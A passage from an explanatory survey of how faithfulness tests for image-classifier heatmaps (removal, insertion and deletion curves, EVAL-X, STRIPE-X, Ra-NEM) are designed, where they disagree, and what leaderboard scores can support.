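| The right animal without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

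ROAR gives two encoding explanations the same score as the complete one, because once the decisive animal is removed, the colour and the other animal carry no information about the label. EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first but ranks the same two encoding explanations above a less informative, non-encoding one. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above the encoding ones.

REAL-X, which Jethani's group designed to avoid encoding, still produced encoding explanations when it could select only one patch. On every image, it selected the right animal without the colour.

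A part-removal test can catch this omission if the tester also removes parts that the explanation leaves out. When the two animals differ, removing the colour should change the classifier's score, because the classifier uses the colour to determine which animal to follow. A tester who removes only the selected patch will find a large effect and wrongly conclude that the explanation is correct.

STRIPE-X has practical drawbacks. Errors in the additional trained models it relies on can distort the score, and the tester has to choose the size of the penalty. Puli and colleagues note that the definition can apply to the data or to a classifier. To test an explanation of a classifier, the labels must come from the classifier's own predictions.

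The outline of a part can also encode the class. Tomczyk and colleagues checked for this by painting every part the average colour while keeping the masks. The part terms of their isolated model identified 0.7% of birds from the shapes alone, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while the version with ordinary attention identified 37.5%.

### Training an explanation for the test

If insertion and deletion curves measure faithfulness, the obvious step is to train a method to do well on them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did this in October 2026 with a method called Ra-NEM. A second network reads the classifier's internal features and produces a heatmap, while the classifier itself stays fixed. Each training step has four parts:

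1. The second network ranks the pixels of an image.
2. The program picks a random number k and keeps the k highest-ranked pixels.
3. It replaces the others with black, a blurred copy or random noise.
4. It adjusts the second network so that the classifier gives a higher probability to the class it originally predicted.

Because k varies, the network learns a ranking that works at every point of the curve. A little random noise in the ranking makes it possible to train the selection step with gradients.

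Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, using four classifiers. Each method's score is its insertion area minus its deletion area. Averaged over the classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, RISE 0.422, integrated gradients 0.374 and plain gradients 0.294. Ra-NEM came first on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, but only fifth on VGG16, scoring 0.139 below RISE. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per heatmap, while RISE took almost 13 seconds.

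Training for the test is defensible because researchers already use these curves to judge heatmap methods, most of which rest on heuristics, so optimising the curves directly is at least consistent. Møller and colleagues also tried to prevent their method from exploiting one fill. On ConvNeXt, its score ranged from 0.261 with blur to 0.466 with black, but it beat RISE and integrated gradients with every fill. On ResNet-50, it needed to remove 16.8% of the image to change the prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE.

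When a second network is trained to select the pixels that explain a classifier's prediction, the main objection is that its test scores are no longer independent evidence. All the fills that replace removed pixels in these tests also occurred in training, and the amount of the image that a tester must remove is closely related to the deletion curve. Training rewards any set of pixels that keeps the probability high, even if the classifier does not normally rely on those pixels and only responds well to the fragment they form. The second network could in principle even encode the predicted class in the shape of its selection, though a classifier that never trained on masks may not be able to decode it.

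Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed with film reviews how easily explanations can be designed to score well. They built them from the model's predicted labels alone. With ten words per review, these explanations reached an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, above the level meant to reveal encoding.

Møller and colleagues use a weight-randomisation check to address the concern that Ra-NEM takes a shortcut and merely outlines the main object. After randomisation, the new heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.051 with the originals, which they take as evidence against this. But the second network learned to read the trained classifier's features, so its output should change when those features become random, even if it had only learned to outline objects.

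Joint effects also mean that a single ranking can't always give the best set of parts at every size. Suppose a tail adds 1 to the class score, while a beak and a wing add 4 together but nothing separately. The best single part is the tail, but the best pair is the beak and wing. Adding the parts in the order beak, wing, tail gives scores of 0, 4 and 5, which is better overall than the 1, 1 and 5 from tail, beak, wing, so the best ranking starts with a part that does nothing by itself. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that real models often break the assumption that each best set contains the next smaller best set, but argue that any single heatmap implicitly relies on it.

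Ra-NEM's values are meaningful only as a ranking, so adding them up inside a beak doesn't estimate the effect of removing the beak. A more independent test would compare the ranking with the effects of removing named parts, using a removal method that training didn't include.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some heatmaps can be no better than guessing for questions about how a model behaves near an input. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up functions of single features, it gives each feature the importance it would have in its own function.

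Suppose a model's only feature is a pixel with brightness 0.8, the reference is black, and the class score is 1 at brightness 0.8 and 0 at black. Completeness requires the pixel's importance to be 1. But the score could be rising or falling at 0.8, since these two scores don't determine the slope there. We therefore can't tell from the importance whether making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the score.

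The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours that a user might want to distinguish, provided that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. For any rule that decides from the heatmap alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly reporting its absence. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a specificity of at most 0.1.

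This doesn't make removal tests impossible. The theorem limits what a user can infer from a heatmap without running the model again, and a removal test runs the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend repeated evaluations. For one feature, they give a procedure that never raises a false alarm and detects a change of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

after n evaluations, where δ is the range of changes to the feature and L limits how steeply the model can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five evaluations give 92%. For ten features at once, they estimate about 20,000 evaluations for over 90%. Finding the effect of one particular edit is much easier, since it takes only one more run of the model.

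The theorem also doesn't show that every complete heatmap must fail a removal test. It applies only when the reference input lies outside the range of changes considered, and replacing a part with the reference, such as black, goes beyond that range. In the one-pixel example, the importance of 1 equals the effect of painting the pixel black. With several parts, joint effects can again make a part's credit differ from the effect of removing it.

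Bilodeau and colleagues tested heatmap methods on three collections of small images and found that all of them performed close to chance, including plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the task was to predict how the output responds when a single pixel changes by up to 10% of its range. Removing a beak is a much larger change, and integrated gradients predicted the order of such effects somewhat better than chance in FunnyBirds.

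A different limit arises when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states a theorem that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on them to different degrees. In its simulations, the order of two features with equal effects flipped about half of the time. A removal test can still show whether one trained network uses the crest or the wing, but a retrained network with the same accuracy may give the opposite result.

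## Do different removal tests agree with one another?

Removal tests often disagree. Two reasonable tests can rank the same heatmap methods differently, and a single test's ranking can change from image to image or when only the fill changes. Some of these differences are noise, which more images or repetitions would reduce. Others would remain however much data was added, because the tests measure different things.

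### When an edge detector wins

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used statistics that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ran the tests on all 10,000 test images. They compared four heatmap methods, including input × gradient and DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They added an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, as a baseline.

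They calculated the AOPC twice, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important, and removed up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels each time. The third score was the correlation between each pixel's importance and the effect of removing that pixel alone. They calculated each score with two ways of filling in the removed pixels, the average colour and random colours.

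In tests that removed the most important pixels first, input × gradient did best when the average colour replaced the removed pixels, and DeepSHAP did best when random colours replaced them. In tests that removed the least important pixels first, input × gradient came last and the edge detector was among the best.

An explanation that ignores the classifier should not do well on a test of faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an edge detector gives low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and that painting these areas in the average colour removes little information. An edge detector could therefore do well when the least important pixels are removed first. They also found that heatmaps with negative values did worse than random removal in this order, except on images where the classifier was less confident. This may be because removing evidence against a class should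 raise its probability, but 59% of the images already had a probability above 0.99, which left little room for an increase.

To find out whether a test ranks the methods alike on every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the disagreement between the rankings from different images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for removing the most important pixels first and replacing them with the average colour. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, it fell to 0.37. When random colours replaced the pixels, alpha was 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without it.

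A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the test is unreliable, because one method might explain images of frogs better and another images of ships. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their study as an illustration that such tests can be unreliable.

### Eight image collections

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to eight image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with more than a dozen heatmap methods. As before, correlations between most of the tests were low, and most tests ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image.

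Gevaert and colleagues disagree with the earlier study about the order of removal. They found strong negative correlations between scores from the two orders. Since a low score is good in one order and a high score is good in the other, this means the two orders mostly agreed, and they suggest that testers can save computation by using just one. The reversal on CIFAR-10 may therefore be specific to that network or to its saturated probabilities, a problem Gevaert and colleagues avoided by measuring class scores.

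They also compared versions of the same test that differed only in the fill. The table gives the correlations on ImageNet when the most important pixels or segments are removed first.

| Test | Constant and blur | Constant and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of pixels | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion of segments | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Insertion of pixels | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

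Insertion depends most on the fill, perhaps because it starts from an image that consists of nothing else.

The higher values are averages of correlations calculated for one heatmap method at a time, so they can stay high even when the ranking of the methods changes. Suppose method A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three images with either fill, while method B scores 2, 3 and 4 with grey and 0, 1 and 2 with noise. The correlation between the fills is perfect for each method, yet B scores higher than A on every image with grey and lower on every image with noise.

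The ranking of explanation methods can also depend on the image collection. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLift and takes much more computation. In most of the tests, it scored better than DeepLift on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits DeepLift scored better on most images in almost every test.

### Choosing the settings to pick the winner

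A researcher could choose a removal test's settings to favour a particular explanation method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström tried this with deletion curves in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024). They varied how many pixels they removed per step, what replaced them, and whether they normalised the heatmap, using only settings common in the literature.

Sometimes changing only the fill for the removed parts changed how the methods ranked. On handwritten digits, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) ranked last of three methods with uniform noise and first with blur. On small chest X-rays, each of the three methods ranked first with at least one fill. A lower area is better, and the best in each row is in bold.

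| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding random sets of features. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, apparently because smaller steps produce more points on the curve and so a larger area. The gradient and KernelSHAP are almost tied in the last two rows, so their order there may be noise. LRP's fall from first place to a distant third is less likely to be noise.

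Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Across four image collections, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. The standard deviations were as high as 0.31, so this is weak evidence for any order. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but it also gives an unsuitable fill as much weight as a suitable one. The researcher still has to choose the settings, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice could make manipulation easier.

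In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) try to make the ranking independent of the fill. They combine the curves for the two orders of removal into one measure by taking the difference between them. A fill that disrupts the classifier wherever it is placed lowers both curves, so taking the difference should cancel out much of this damage. They report consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding features.

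The stable rankings in the ImageNet test with 16 squares suggest that fine-tuning the classifier on images with missing regions can also help. But agreement between fills doesn't prove that the shared ranking is right, since all versions of the test could score the same kind of heatmap highly for the wrong reason.

### Disagreement that is noise

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus, a program that checks how reliable such tests are. It changes the image or the network's weights too slightly to alter the prediction, then recalculates the scores. A reliable test should still rank the heatmap methods in the same order. The program also makes changes large enough to alter the prediction, which should clearly change the scores.

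On ImageNet, they ranked three heatmap methods with two removal tests, pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels, much like Sensitivity-n for a single n. After the small changes, the methods kept their ranks 71 to 72% of the time under pixel flipping and 33 to 34% of the time under faithfulness correlation. Shuffling three methods at random leaves a third of them in place on average, so the ranking from faithfulness correlation was about as stable as a random one.

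Sampling is a likely cause. An ImageNet photograph usually has 50,176 pixels after resizing, and a few random sets cover very few of the possible combinations. Gevaert and colleagues measured this kind of noise directly by calculating Sensitivity-n 100 times for the same images. They compared the square of the average score with the variance of the repeated scores:

signal-to-noise ratio = μ²/σ²

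If the repeated scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio of the squared mean to the variance is 4. On the three collections of large images, removing random sets of whole segments instead of single pixels gave a much higher ratio. This kind of disagreement is not evidence about the heatmaps, and a tester can reduce it by drawing more sets or removing larger regions.

A stable test can still measure the wrong thing, as Hedström and colleagues warn in their MetaQuantus study. One score in the study, complexity, measures only how evenly a heatmap spreads its importance. It never uses the classifier's response to an edited image, yet its ranking of the three methods stayed the same every time after small changes.

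### Disagreement about what to measure

Tests can also conflict when there is no noise. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four features, a beak, wing, tail and crest, each either present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing the beak alone lowers it by 12, the wing by 3, the tail by 2 and the crest by 1. The features interact, so the score for a pair can't be calculated from these four numbers.

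The table compares three explanations of this model. The second column gives the infidelity for single removals, where lower is better. The other two columns concern the two features with the highest importance. With a good explanation, the model's score is high when only these two are kept and falls sharply when both are removed.

| Importance of beak, wing, tail, crest | Infidelity | Score with only the top two | Fall without the top two |
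|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **7** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first gives the exact effect of removing each part on its own, but a bird with only a beak and a wing scores only 1. The second identifies the pair of parts that gives the highest score when only those parts are kept, and the third identifies the pair whose removal lowers the score most. Repeating the tests would give the same numbers.

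The common formal account behind this example writes a test as

Faith(e) = 𝒜[ℓ(x, x′)] over altered inputs x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and x is the original input. The tests differ in the other three terms: the altered inputs (ν), what counts as a favourable response (ℓ) and how the responses are combined (𝒜), usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

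The eight tests fall into three groups. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation check whether the importances predict changes in the classifier's score. AOPC and two similar tests check whether disturbing the features marked as important changes the output. Insertion and two others check whether those features are enough to support the output, or whether changing the rest makes little difference. This account covers tests that hold the model and the explanation fixed, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model and would need extending to cover tests that recompute the explanation.

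Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the eight scores reflect different but legitimate interpretations of an explanation. They distinguish this from disagreement over what faithfulness means and from errors in measuring an agreed quantity. Their argument is convincing for the formulas, but a constructed example can't show how often the scores conflict on real heatmaps. The studies of fills and random pixel sets show that measurement error is common too.

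They advise choosing a test by what the explanation will be used for, then reporting the choices and the reasons for them. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to people who are refused credit. Such a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so they argue that the comparison should be with an applicant close to the approval threshold, not with an ideal one. By the same reasoning, someone testing an explanation of how a classifier recognized a bird should remove the beak if the explanation claims that the classifier needed it, and everything except the beak if the explanation claims that the beak was enough.

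### A case from breast imaging

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a vision transformer that labels breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model correctly labelled 57% of the 116 test scans. They compared heatmaps mainly by their deletion areas, which they calculated from the model's confidence.

Three of the methods fill the removed patches with black, white, and the lowest brightness in the scan, respectively. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches, so it needs no fill. A lower area is better.

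| Heatmap | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Gradient attention rollout is a version of rollout that uses gradients to make the heatmap specific to one class. The best heatmap was only 0.009 better than a random order with black patches, but 0.176 better with attention masking.

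In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two of the six methods with every kind of removal. Only their order changed, by differences well within the confidence intervals. Gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% of the removal and Grad-CAM did better on insertion, but these differences were also well within the confidence intervals. The figures therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the method of removal. The fill clearly changed whether the test could distinguish a good heatmap from a random one.

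The choice of class had a larger effect. Some attention-based heatmaps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues made the comparison fairer by averaging the other methods' heatmaps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, while HiResCAM's rose only from 0.417 to 0.421. Grad-CAM therefore went from better than HiResCAM to worse, and the confidence intervals did not overlap in either comparison. A heatmap averaged over the classes shows what matters to any of them, so it is less suited to a test that tracks confidence in a single class.

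Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking for transformers, partly because it produced wider gaps between methods. Wide gaps are useful in a test, but they don't alone prove that the ranking is correct. Poolpol and colleagues also recommend comparing class-specific heatmaps separately from other heatmaps, and testing heatmaps before interpreting them clinically, because a map can highlight a lesion without reflecting what the model used. They say that patch size and the choice between the predicted and the true class can also matter, but they did not vary either one.

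### What a leaderboard number can support

A single leaderboard score can support the claim that one method did better than another on average for a given classifier, image collection, and way of removing parts and scoring the results, but only if the gap between the methods' scores is larger than the variation between repeated runs. It doesn't show that the method is the most faithful in general, because the ranking can change with the fill, the images or the class.

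It is also a poor guide to the quality of any one explanation. If DeepSHAP scores better than DeepLift on 70% of the images in a test, a user who always chooses DeepSHAP gets the lower-scoring heatmap on up to 30% of them. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of images on which one method beats another, as well as the average difference.

They suggest that anyone choosing a method should compare methods on their own images and model. The tester first picks a baseline, such as random importances or an edge detector, and a few tests that are consistent and don't duplicate one another. The tester then drops methods that fail the weight-randomisation check, keeps those that clearly beat the baseline, and compares the remaining methods in pairs. If the tests still conflict, the choice depends on which claim the user needs the explanation to support.
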